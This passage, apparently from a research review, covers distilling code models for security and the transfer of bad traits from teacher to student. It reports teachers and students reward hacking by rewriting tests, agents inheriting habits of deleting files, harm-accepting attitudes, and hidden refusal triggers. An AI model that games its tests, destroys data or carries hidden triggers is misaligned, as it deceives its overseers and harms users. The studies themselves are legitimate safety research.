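| R1 student, Qwen 32B | 74 → 63 | 63.4 → 85.2 | 46.9 → 54.1 | 53.2 → 55.3 |
| R1 student, Qwen 14B | 55 → 49 | 53.7 → 75.4 | 29.6 → 37.1 | 52.0 → 45.0 |
| R1 student, Llama 70B | 67 → 62 | 60.9 → 79.8 | 40.8 → 49.2 | 53.8 → 55.3 |

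All four students wrote more programs that both worked and were secure. But each student's share of working programs on CWEval fell, by 5 to 13 points, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that SecPI preserves functional correctness. On LiveCodeBench, which doesn't test security, two students lost about seven points and two gained slightly. On BaxBench, scores for code that both worked and was secure rose by only 1.6 to 3.6 points, after extra training to teach the students the benchmark's unusual format.

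Three of these students had already learned from R1's ordinary answers, and 54–63% of their working programs were secure. Further training on R1's answers to the security prompt raised this to 75–85%. The same teacher can therefore produce much more useful security data when a developer prompts it for security.

For QwQ, the prompt alone worked almost as well as training. When Wang and colleagues gave the untrained model the detailed security prompt, its joint score on CWEval was 60.7%, 1.5 points below the trained version, and its LiveCodeBench score did not fall. A team that controls every prompt might therefore prefer to keep using the security prompt. For the other three models, training beat the prompt by 2.5 to 6 points.

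Using a stronger teacher, R1, also helped. QwQ reached 56.8% after training on its own answers to the security prompt and 62.2% after training on R1's. Training the 32-billion-parameter R1 student on its own answers raised its joint score by less than a point, while training it on R1's answers raised the score by seven points.

The choice of problems mattered even more. When Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with contest problems from LiveCodeBench and the same security prompt, QwQ's joint score fell from 48.2% to 45.9%. It rose to 55.8% with practical problems that the filter had classed as unrelated to security. Contest problems rarely involve files, databases or web pages, so few real weaknesses can come up in the teacher's answers. Much of the distillation data for code models consists of such problems, and a security prompt may do little to improve it.

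When the teacher's prompt named the exact security weakness, the resulting student was worse, even though this kind of prompt worked best for an untrained model. The teacher's reasoning then did not include a search for the weakness, so the student had no example of that search to learn from.

SecPI's benefits extended beyond its training examples. All four students improved on CWEval's tasks in languages other than Python. QwQ also improved on memory-safety tasks after training only on injection problems, and on injection tasks after training only on memory-safety problems. The size of these gains across problem types is unclear because the published table gives a joint score of 73.3% and a secure share of 51.3% for the same test, and a joint score can't be higher than the secure share among working programs.

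### Secure-Instruct starts from catalogued weaknesses

SecPI looks for security problems in existing exercises. *Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) instead used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write new examples from the descriptions and code samples of 44 weaknesses on MITRE's website.

They did this in two ways. In one, the teachers wrote vulnerable programs and then repaired them. The researchers kept a pair only if two static analysers, CodeQL and SonarQube, both found the flaw before the repair and neither found it afterwards. This left 856 pairs covering 25 weaknesses. In the other, the teachers wrote secure programs directly, and the researchers kept 15,600 in which neither analyser found a flaw. A language model then wrote a task description for each program, and the students learned to write the program from the description. Generating the larger dataset cost about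 $220.

The table shows the students' results, in per cent, before and after training on the 15,600 secure programs. CWEBench is the researchers' own set of 93 tasks, scored with CodeQL.

| Student | Secure on CWEBench | Working and secure on CWEval | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 47.6 → 69.8 | 8.9 → 22.9 | 25.5 → 35.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.5 → 66.4 | 12.5 → 18.3 | 23.0 → 25.9 |
| CodeGen2-7B | 48.8 → 57.0 | 7.4 → 7.5 | 15.3 → 16.3 |
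| StarCoder-1B | 55.4 → 67.5 | 6.1 → 7.4 | 11.7 → 10.9 |

All four students improved by at least eight points when scored with CodeQL, but only CodeLlama and Mistral improved clearly on CWEval's exploit tests. CodeQL had helped select the training programs, so the students may partly have learned to write code that CodeQL accepts. Li and colleagues checked 291 programs that CodeQL had passed and found them all secure, but did not check whether those programs worked or whether CodeQL had flagged secure programs.

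CodeLlama's gain probably isn't due only to better programming. The SafeCoder version of the same model also improved on HumanEval, to 32.0%, but its joint score on CWEval fell to 7.1%.

Showing student models vulnerable programs made little difference to the security of their code. Li and colleagues compared training data with and without vulnerable programs, at nearly equal size, and each student's share of secure programs on CWEBench differed by no more than three percentage points. The training method also differed, because only the training with vulnerable programs included a penalty for writing them. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) uses a related design in which GPT-4o writes a secure and an insecure program for each task, with reasoning for both, and then revises the secure one using feedback from two analysers.

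### R2Vul teaches students to recognise flawed reasoning

*R2Vul* (Weyssow, Li and colleagues, 2025) also trained students on good and bad examples, but to find vulnerabilities in existing functions rather than to write code. The teacher was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and the students were smaller versions of the same model with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

For each function, the researchers told the teacher whether it was vulnerable and asked for an explanation. If it was, they also supplied the catalogued weakness and a description of the real vulnerability. They then gave the teacher the opposite label and asked for another explanation, which produced plausible reasoning for a wrong conclusion. The students trained on both with ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. For valid reasoning $y^+$ and flawed reasoning $y^-$ about function $x$, the loss is

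$$L = -\log P(y^+ \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y^+ \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y^- \mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the valid reasoning. The second, with weight $\lambda = 0.3$, trains the student to assign a higher probability to the valid reasoning than to the flawed reasoning.

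Weyssow and colleagues scored the students with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of flaws that the model finds. On C functions, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 76.8%, compared with 70.8% after fine-tuning on valid reasoning alone. The teacher's best score was 66.7%, but flagging every function would have scored about 65%, because about half were vulnerable. The students could surpass their teacher because it was given the correct labels when it generated their training data.

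Finding flaws is harder in realistic code, where most functions are safe. The same student scored 85.5% on equal numbers of safe and vulnerable Java functions, but 39.2% when there were ten safe functions for every vulnerable one. The study didn't test whether students that had learned to recognise flaws wrote code with fewer flaws. A developer could use such a model to screen a teacher's programs before distillation, but would need to allow for false alarms.

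### The missing comparison of teacher and student

No published study appears to run the same exploit tests on a teacher, its student and that student before distillation. SecPI measures students before and after training but doesn't report R1's score.

The closest comparison is in *aiXamine* (2025), a broad evaluation of safety and security. *aiXamine* gave Qwen2.5-14B a code-security score of 72.3% and DeepSeek's R1 student of the same size 68.0%. For the 7-billion-parameter pair, the scores were 71.5% and 59.3%. A model listed as "Deepseek Chat" scored 78.0%, but R1 has no entry of its own.

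These figures suggest that the R1 students write less secure code, but they can't show that distillation caused it. As in the China Unicom tests of refusal, the R1 models were compared with instruction-tuned models, but DeepSeek had built these two students from other models. There is also no joint score to show how many of the programs worked.

The R1 students may also have had trouble with the test format. On two language tasks where guessing between two possible answers would score about 50%, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 0%. The software may have failed to read its answers, and a similar fault could have affected the code tests.

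A better experiment would start with one small model that already follows instructions and train four copies of it on the same practical programming problems. The copies would learn from different answers:

- the teacher's ordinary answers that pass functional tests
- the teacher's ordinary answers that pass both functional and exploit tests
- the teacher's answers to a security prompt, filtered by functional tests, with the prompt removed before training
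- the small model's own answers that pass functional tests, which would show the effect of further training without a teacher

The researchers would then run the teacher, the original small model and all four copies on the same exploit tests. They would need many tasks, because in Kadam's experiments differences on CWEval had a margin of error of five to nine points, about as large as most of SecPI's gains on that benchmark.

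To see whether students inherit particular flaws, the researchers could look at tasks where the teacher writes a working but vulnerable program and the original small model writes a working, secure one. If the copy trained on the teacher's ordinary answers writes vulnerable programs for these tasks more often than the copy trained on the small model's own answers, the teacher has probably passed the flaws on.

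## Reward hacking and hidden traits passed from teacher to student, 2025 and 2026

Distillation can also give a student new bad habits. Some are visible in the training data, for example when the teacher passes a test by rewriting it. Others reach the student through data that look harmless even to a careful reader, so deleting visibly bad examples does not stop them.

### Cheating in an arithmetic game

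Developers often distil a small model and then improve it with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded attempts at a task more likely. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a few of the teacher's answers are cheats.

In the task, the model must combine a set of numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 23, a correct answer is 3 × 5 + 8. The model works with two Python files, one containing the problem and a blank for the answer, and the other containing the test that checks the answer. Because it can edit both files, it can cheat by changing the problem, for example by lowering the target to 16 and answering 3 + 5 + 8, or by changing the test so that it always returns "true".

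The task has two rewards. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, even if the model has edited it, and the true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem. An attempt that earns the proxy reward but not the true one is reward hacking. The researchers trained the models on the proxy reward, plus a small reward for correct formatting, and used the true reward only to measure reward hacking.

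The teacher was OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated without prompting when it could not find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues kept every answer that passed the test, as distillation projects usually do. That left 15,599 examples, of which roughly 190 (about 1.2%) were cheats.

They first trained eight small models with reinforcement learning, without any distillation. Two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the game. The researchers then distilled o4-mini's answers into the models that had not learned to cheat and repeated the reinforcement learning. The students hardly cheated at first, so a test straight after distillation would have found little wrong. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B came to cheat in 80% to 90% of their attempts.

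Not every student did this. Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to zero throughout, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in the models' earlier training may explain the resistance, but they did not test this.

To test whether some small models had resisted cheating because they saw too few cheats, the researchers made training sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. All three models trained on these sets learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% with every set, though more slowly with fewer cheats. With 5% cheats, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With 10% or 20%, both reached about 45% to 52%. The Qwen2.5-3B result is weaker evidence that the distilled cheats were responsible, because a version of that model had already learned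 to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of cheats matters, not the size of the dataset. But this experiment kept the dataset's size fixed while raising the number of cheats from 100 to 400, so it can't separate the effect of their share from the effect of their number. Comparing the two experiments gives better evidence. Llama-3.2-3B cheated far more after learning from 100 cheats among 2,000 examples than after learning from about 190 among 15,599. The share seems to matter, although the larger set also contained many more honest solutions.

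### From the game to ordinary programming

The students also cheated on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave them HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests and hid the rest. GPT-5-nano then judged whether each program that passed the visible tests had cheated, for example by copying the expected answers into the code. The share of cheats rose from 3% for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after distillation and reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after distillation and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning. GPT-5-nano's agreement with human judges was only moderate to substantial, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the increases are large.

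The method of cheating changed too. In the arithmetic game, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, while on HumanEval it wrote programs that fitted the visible tests. A general tendency to exploit the grader therefore carried over, rather than one particular trick.

Removing the cheats before distillation prevented the problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then cheated in almost none of its attempts during the same reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of the arithmetic problems honestly, more than with any other remedy the researchers tried. This result is also the best evidence that the few cheats in the data, rather than distillation in general, caused the problem.

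### Subliminal learning

The cheats in o4-mini's answers were there for anyone to find. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the data show no sign of the trait that the student picks up. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. The teacher receives a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, telling it that it loves cats.
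2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Another copy of the same model trains on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. It then answers questions such as which animal it likes best.

After training, the student chooses cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues obtained this effect reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, but less consistently with open models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the original experiments passed traits through code and written reasoning as well as lists of numbers.

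Transfer worked mainly when teacher and student started from the same model, and a short calculation suggests why. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of that starting model, and let $\theta_0 + \delta$ be the teacher's parameters after a small change that gives it the trait. For an input $x$, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's raw scores with respect to its parameters. The teacher's scores on $x$ then differ from the starting model's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference between the scores, its parameters change by

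$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \delta, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The quantity $\delta \cdot \Delta$ measures the student's movement in the direction the teacher took. It can't be negative for any $x$, so training even on a list of numbers moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst not away from it. This guarantee doesn't hold if the student starts from different parameters, because its $J$ is then different. The calculation also assumes that the changes are small and that the student is trained on the teacher's scores, so it makes subliminal learning plausible but doesn't prove that a student trained on written text will acquire any particular trait.

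### One direction in the model's internal activity

A language model represents each token of a text internally as a long list of numbers. Adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to these numbers can change the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues proposed that an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's output.

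They measured both vectors as average differences over the training prompts $x$:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(\text{trait}, x) - h_0(\text{neutral}, x)\big], \qquad v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_s(\text{neutral}, x) - h_0(\text{neutral}, x)\big]$$

Here $h_0$ is the original model's internal activity, $h_s$ is the trained student's, and "trait" and "neutral" are the two system prompts. During training, the student's vector turned steadily towards the teacher's. When a student learned from ordinary numbers instead, the similarity between the two vectors stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

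Blank and colleagues then tested whether the vectors cause the transfer by intervening on them. When they removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing the numbers, students trained on those numbers showed almost none of the trait. The trait still passed to students when they dropped the instruction about cats and added the vector instead. Undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of the trait, so a single direction accounts for most of the effect but not all.

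The researchers repeated the experiment with code. The teacher, instructed to love cats, answered programming prompts. They discarded every answer containing the word "cat" and used a second model to remove answers with subtler references. The student still came to prefer cats, and one direction again accounted for the transfer. This shows that code can carry a hidden preference, though a preference for cats is very different from a habit of writing insecure code.

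The steering-vector account also helps explain why some traits pass to students and others don't. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals and found that they passed more readily when the corresponding vector changed the original model's answers. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't change its answers, and students learned none of those four preferences.

The same account also explains why the teacher and student need to share a base model. A steering vector has recognisable effects, such as mentions of cats, and side effects specific to one model, such as a slight preference for certain numbers. Filtering removes the recognisable effects but leaves the side effects, which are not linked to cats in another model.

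### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues, also writing in June 2026, gave a less general explanation. Most open-model experiments on subliminal learning use LoRA, whose added parameters change a weight matrix $W_0$ to

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ scales the change. The number $r$, called the rank, limits how complex the change can be. A liking for cats passed most strongly at rank 8, and a liking for eagles, owls or wolves at rank 64. The effect was weaker at much lower and much higher ranks. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter of the model, it disappeared.

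The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student was trained with Qwen's default prompt, which begins by telling the model that it is Qwen. It chose wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, 19.9% with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, and 12.9% with an empty prompt. In related tests on cats and eagles, switching off the LoRA parameters only where the word "Qwen" appeared removed most of the preference. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of particular settings.

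Both groups found no transfer in open models under full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues also found that, at ranks below 64, a single direction in the learned parameters was enough to reproduce most of the effect.

The two groups disagree about which optimizers and models produce subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues obtained it only with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the training step size separately for each parameter. Nief and colleagues obtained it with plain gradient descent after tuning the settings, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result. Blank and colleagues also report subliminal learning in Llama-3.1-8B, where Nief and colleagues did not find it.

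The remaining dispute is about how general the effect is. Blank and colleagues found that students learned the vector used to steer their teacher even when it was random and meaningless, and sometimes learned it weakly under full fine-tuning too. In their view, LoRA only makes a general process strong enough to show in the student's answers. Nief and colleagues regard the transfer itself as an artifact of LoRA.

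Either way, these conditions are common. Developers use LoRA because it costs less than full fine-tuning, and several code-distillation methods, including Adversarial Knowledge Distillation, rely on it. Developers also tend to run a student with the same prompt format used in its training.

### Deletion habits in agent records

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether an agent's tendency to delete things could pass from teacher to student in a similar way to a harmless liking for cats.

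The teacher, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, was trained on 150 tasks in which deleting a file or closing an account was the right response. It then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing files or recording test results. A filter removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "purge" or "wipe". The student, another copy of Llama-3.1-8B, was trained on the remaining plans. It was then tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete the item or do something reversible, like archiving it.

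In the first test, the student only had to say what it would do. In the second, it used tools over up to eight turns, could investigate the problem before acting, and saw the results. Two control students learned from teachers without the deletion habit. One of these teachers had trained on random harmless tasks, and the other on the same 150 tasks as the deletion teacher, with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one. The table gives percentages.

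| Model | Chose a destructive action first, single turn | Chose a destructive action first, several turns | Episodes that ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Control student, random tasks | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Control student, reversible actions | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the deletion teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

In the single-turn test, the deletion teacher's student had a rate 34.3 points above the original model's. Only part of this increase came from the teacher's habit, because the control students became more destructive too. The teachers' plans were short and went straight to one action, and students that copied this style sometimes went straight to a deletion. When the agents could investigate first, the controls returned almost to normal, but the deletion teacher's student stayed 20.0 points above the control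 trained on reversible actions. That difference is the better estimate of the habit's effect.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. Over three training runs, the student's single-turn rates were 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8%, the lowest barely above the reversible-action control's 6.9%. Transfer to a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, was even less reliable. Its average rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of its three runs ended at 3.6%, below where it started. Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, each distilled from a teacher of the same size, became more destructive in every run.

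The student differed only in its default choice in unclear cases, and a developer would not have noticed the change from its ordinary performance. It did about as well as the original model on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and it usually obeyed when a task explicitly forbade deletion.

Dang and colleagues could not find how the habit passed from teacher to student. The visible actions do not explain it, because the plans that survived the filter were slightly more cautious than the control teacher's. The filter itself may have contributed. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the deletion teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so some kinds of task disappeared from the training data. A student could learn from which plans remained, even if each one was harmless. However, at the two larger sizes the filter kept most of the data and the habit still passed, so heavy filtering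 can't be the whole explanation.

These agents chose from a short menu of office tools. The researchers also ran a test on TerminalBench, a set of realistic command-line tasks, with a teacher that gave every user full access to files. The student's first permission command gave every user full access in two of 26 tasks, compared with none for the original model. Two cases are too few to count as evidence, so how often such habits would pass between real coding agents is still unknown.

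### Attitudes to harm in correct answers

Most distillation projects train on a teacher's correct answers to useful questions, not on number lists or heavily filtered plans. *Imprinting* is the study closest to that practice.

One of its three teachers was an unmodified Qwen3-32B. The researchers trained the other two on 22 short scenarios, one to accept a risk to people in order to reach a goal and the other to avoid the risk. They kept only science and engineering questions that every teacher could answer correctly, then used the teachers' answers to train students built on other base models.

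The test, ManagerBench, puts the student in charge of an operation and makes it choose between its objective and people's safety. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each student avoided the harmful option.

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The two altered teachers scored 24.9% and 56.3%, a difference of 31 points. The two Qwen students differed by 28 points, although they had learned only from correct answers to academic questions.

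When the researchers repeated the experiment with a Mistral teacher, the differences were smaller, and the Granite students hardly differed. The harm-avoiding students also became more reluctant to act when only property was at risk, so part of what they learned was general caution. The questions did not involve programming. The teachers' attitudes were also deliberately opposed, so ordinary teachers would probably differ less.

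Refusal tests did not detect the change, since the students showed no consistent difference in how they handled openly harmful requests. This problem is therefore separate from the loss of refusals. It could matter for coding agents, which sometimes have to choose between finishing a task and respecting a safeguard. In another test, an agent's permitted tools kept failing, and it could use a tool whose name made clear that it was harmful. Students of the harm-accepting teacher used that tool more often than students of the harm-avoiding one.

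These students did not share a starting model with their teacher, which seems to conflict with the experiments on number lists. But full sentences can carry more of a teacher's traits than three-digit numbers can. A more cautious teacher may word its explanations differently, in ways any model can learn from, even if the answer doesn't mention safety.

The attitude also passed to the students in on-policy distillation, where they read no text by the teacher. The Granite student avoided harm in 33.4% of cases when trained with the harm-accepting teacher and in 42.5% when trained with the harm-avoiding one.

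### Broad tendencies and hidden triggers

A teacher's attitude to harm can affect almost everything it writes, whereas a hidden trigger changes its behaviour only when a particular signal appears. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* tested teachers with a hidden trigger for refusal, as well as teachers that had gained broad knowledge of a benchmark's subject by training on its questions.

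Students learned from the teachers' text or from their token probabilities, using either lists of numbers or general instructions from the Dolly dataset. The training data contained no benchmark questions or examples of triggered refusals. GPQA and ARC-Challenge are sets of science questions. The table shows averages over four students, and its last row is for the trigger that passed to students most readily.

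| Measure | Text, numbers | Probabilities, numbers | Text, instructions | Probabilities, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on GPQA (points) | 3.2 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Gain on ARC-Challenge (points) | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Refused when the trigger appeared (%) | 1.1 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 57.5 |

Students picked up a little benchmark knowledge from the teacher in all four cases. They picked up triggered refusals in large numbers only when they matched the teacher's probabilities on general instructions. A teacher with a hidden trigger writes normally without the trigger, so that text contains almost no sign of the hidden behaviour, though the teacher's probabilities may still reveal it.

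The evidence on triggers is stronger than the evidence on knowledge. Most results come from a single training run, and the gains on GPQA are only a few questions each. The clearest gain was on ARC-Challenge, where Qwen3-0.6B scored 56.3% after training on number lists from the benchmark-trained teacher and 47.4% after training on lists from an ordinary one. These students apparently underwent full fine-tuning, so if the result holds up, hidden transfer does not always depend on LoRA.

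Dang and colleagues saw a similar contrast. They trained a teacher to delete things only after a trigger phrase, and none of its students inherited the condition. The teacher had only partly learned the condition, though, so the students may have had little to inherit.

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, examined the case in which the trigger does appear in the training data. Of the 3,000 prompts they used for distillation, 150 contained it. They measured whether a model reacted to the trigger in particular or to any odd-looking text. Their measure, selectivity, is

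$$S = A - \bar{C}$$

where $A$ is the share of prompts with the trigger that the model refuses and $\bar{C}$ is the average share that it refuses when a meaningless substitute takes the trigger's place. One group of Qwen teachers refused 96% of prompts with the trigger and 51% with a substitute, a selectivity of 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19%, so the hidden behaviour had largely failed to pass.

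They also trained students without a teacher on the same prompts, using human-written answers and the same fixed refusal wherever the trigger appeared. The table compares the two groups of students.

| Family | Trigger always in the same place: with teacher | Without teacher | Trigger in varying places: with teacher | Without teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.51 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Llama | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
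| Gemma | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

When the trigger always appeared in the same place, the Llama and Gemma students learned it from the 150 examples almost as well without a teacher as with one. The Qwen student, the smallest of the three with half a billion parameters, needed the teacher. Most of the help came from the teacher's text, which alone brought the student's selectivity to 0.40, and matching the teacher's probabilities raised it to 0.51. Training on text therefore gives much less protection when the data contains the trigger.

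A student can also react to substitutes for the trigger more often than its teacher does. When the trigger's position varied, Gemma teachers refused 14% of prompts that contained a substitute, and their students refused 26%. A test that used only the exact trigger would show the students refusing less often than their teachers and would miss the increase in false alarms.

### What filtering can and cannot remove

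Filters work best against bad examples that someone can define and check. Khalifa and colleagues could remove every cheat because their game has an exact answer that the model cannot alter. For ordinary code, the closest equivalent is a set of hidden tests that the teacher cannot edit, and a check for changes to the test files. The usual filter keeps any solution that passes the visible tests, so it lets through cheats designed to pass them.

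Some remedies used during reinforcement learning worked less well. Instructing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to tamper with the tests reduced its cheating, but the stricter version also stopped it from solving any problems honestly. Reducing the reward for detected cheats worked better. It also lowered the share of cheats on HumanEval from 38% to 15%, still well above the original model's 3%.

Hidden traits are much harder to filter because no single example looks wrong. Dang and colleagues added a second filter, a language model that checked for any hint of destructive intent. It caught test examples that the keyword list had missed but found only one more plan to remove from the training data, and the student's average rate of destructive choices did not fall.

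*Imprinting* tested a finer method, which leaves out of the training loss the positions in the answers where the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers would have chosen different next words. These positions made up about 2% of the text and were mostly ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out reduced the difference between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and between the two Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not help. The method needs two teachers with known, opposite attitudes, which a developer with one suspect teacher would not have.

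Having a third model rewrite the answers did not remove the difference either, and sometimes introduced another shift. Training the students afterwards with DPO on general safety preferences made them avoid harm more often. However, the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm in only 39.3% of cases, compared with 52.1% for the student of the unmodified teacher.

Checking a small sample first may give false reassurance. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, trained students on increasing amounts of filtered data unrelated to the teacher's trait. When the trait was a liking for tigers, students trained on little data sometimes preferred lions, and more data tended to shift them towards tigers. The teacher's preferred animal stood out from all the alternatives in 2 of 16 cases with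 1,000 examples, and in 14 with 40,000. Repeating a small set of examples did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

A more worrying trait also grew with the number of training examples. Students of a teacher instructed to be evil gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of test questions after 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. A developer who tested a student trained on a small pilot set could easily underestimate how often a student trained on the full dataset would give unsafe answers.

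Testing behaviour is therefore more informative than inspecting the data. To check a student trained by a suspect teacher, a developer can train a second student on the same number of answers to the same prompts from an ordinary teacher, then give both students tasks where the right action is unclear. Any difference larger than the usual variation between training runs must come from the suspect teacher's answers. These tests reveal only the traits someone thought to look for, and a student that misbehaves only in response to a hidden trigger can pass them all if the trigger never comes up.

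## Training students on their own attempts, 2025 and 2026

A student that learns from a teacher's text trains only on situations the teacher got into. When the student later writes a program by itself, each token depends on the ones it has already written, including some the teacher would not have chosen. If it writes such a token once in a thousand on average, about 63% of its 1,000-token answers contain at least one. The student is then continuing a text unlike those it trained on, so further mistakes become more likely. For example, if the teacher never misspells a variable name, its programs contain no examples of noticing and correcting that error. The problem is worse for agents, because a wrong edit changes the files they read in later steps.

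On-policy distillation trains the student on its own attempts. *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation* (Jang, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea in language models to ImitKD (2020), which mixed the student's text with existing text. Generalized knowledge distillation (GKD) allowed training entirely on the student's text, and MiniLLM used a different measure of disagreement between student and teacher, reverse KL divergence.

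### One round of on-policy distillation

1. The student receives a problem and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the problem and the student's answer. At every position it computes the probabilities of the next token, but it writes nothing itself.
3. A program compares the two models' probabilities at each position.
4. Training adjusts the student to reduce the difference, and the student writes new answers.

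For a problem $x$ and a student's answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, the usual loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^s}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^s(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p^t(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Training now uses reverse KL divergence, which puts the student's probabilities first and penalizes the student for generating output that the teacher gives low probability. Soft-label training uses forward KL, which puts the teacher's probabilities first and penalizes the student for giving low probability to output that the teacher gives high probability.

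Suppose a program could continue equally well with a `for` loop or a `while` loop, but `print` would be a mistake. The table compares two imperfect students.

| | `for` | `while` | `print` | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Student A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Student B | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Student A writes both kinds of loop but makes the mistake 40% of the time. Student B almost always writes `for` and rarely makes the mistake. Forward KL favours A, and reverse KL favours B. A small model that can't learn everything its teacher can do may be more useful with one reliable method than with several unreliable ones.

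Many implementations score only the token the student wrote, using $\log p^t(y_t) - \log p^s(y_t)$ as the reward. When student A writes `print`, the reward is $\log(0.02/0.40)$, or about −3.0, so training makes `print` less likely. When it writes `for`, the reward is about +0.5. Averaged over A's choices, the reward is −0.90, the negative of the reverse KL. The method therefore resembles reinforcement learning, but with a reward for every token instead of the usual single reward for the finished program.

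Jang and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The student scored 22.9% on HumanEval after on-policy distillation, compared with 26.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The choice of divergence may explain this poor result. The distillation apparently used forward KL, which encourages a student to spread its probability widely. Such a student might be expected to benefit more from repeated attempts, and with ten attempts per problem the on-policy student was slightly ahead (35.3% against 34.6%).

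Forward KL can also make training unstable, because its gradient contains the ratio $p^t/p^s$. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.0001, the ratio is 5,000. Veto replaces the teacher's probabilities with a target proportional to $p^t \cdot (p^s)^\beta$, which stays small until the student gives the token a meaningful probability. $\beta$ falls to zero during training, so the target gradually becomes the teacher's distribution. Veto raised the student's HumanEval score to 29.0%.

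### SWE-OPD trains coding agents on their own runs

*SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied on-policy distillation to agents that fix bugs in real software projects. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted 5,000 tasks, and the teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, then scored every token the student had written. Both models read the file contents and test results, but the student did not train on them. Training included failed and unfinished attempts, since the teacher can score those too.

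The table shows the percentage of reports resolved, averaged over four test runs. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, and SWE-bench Multilingual covers several programming languages.

| Training | Verified | Pro | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 35.9 | 43.0 |
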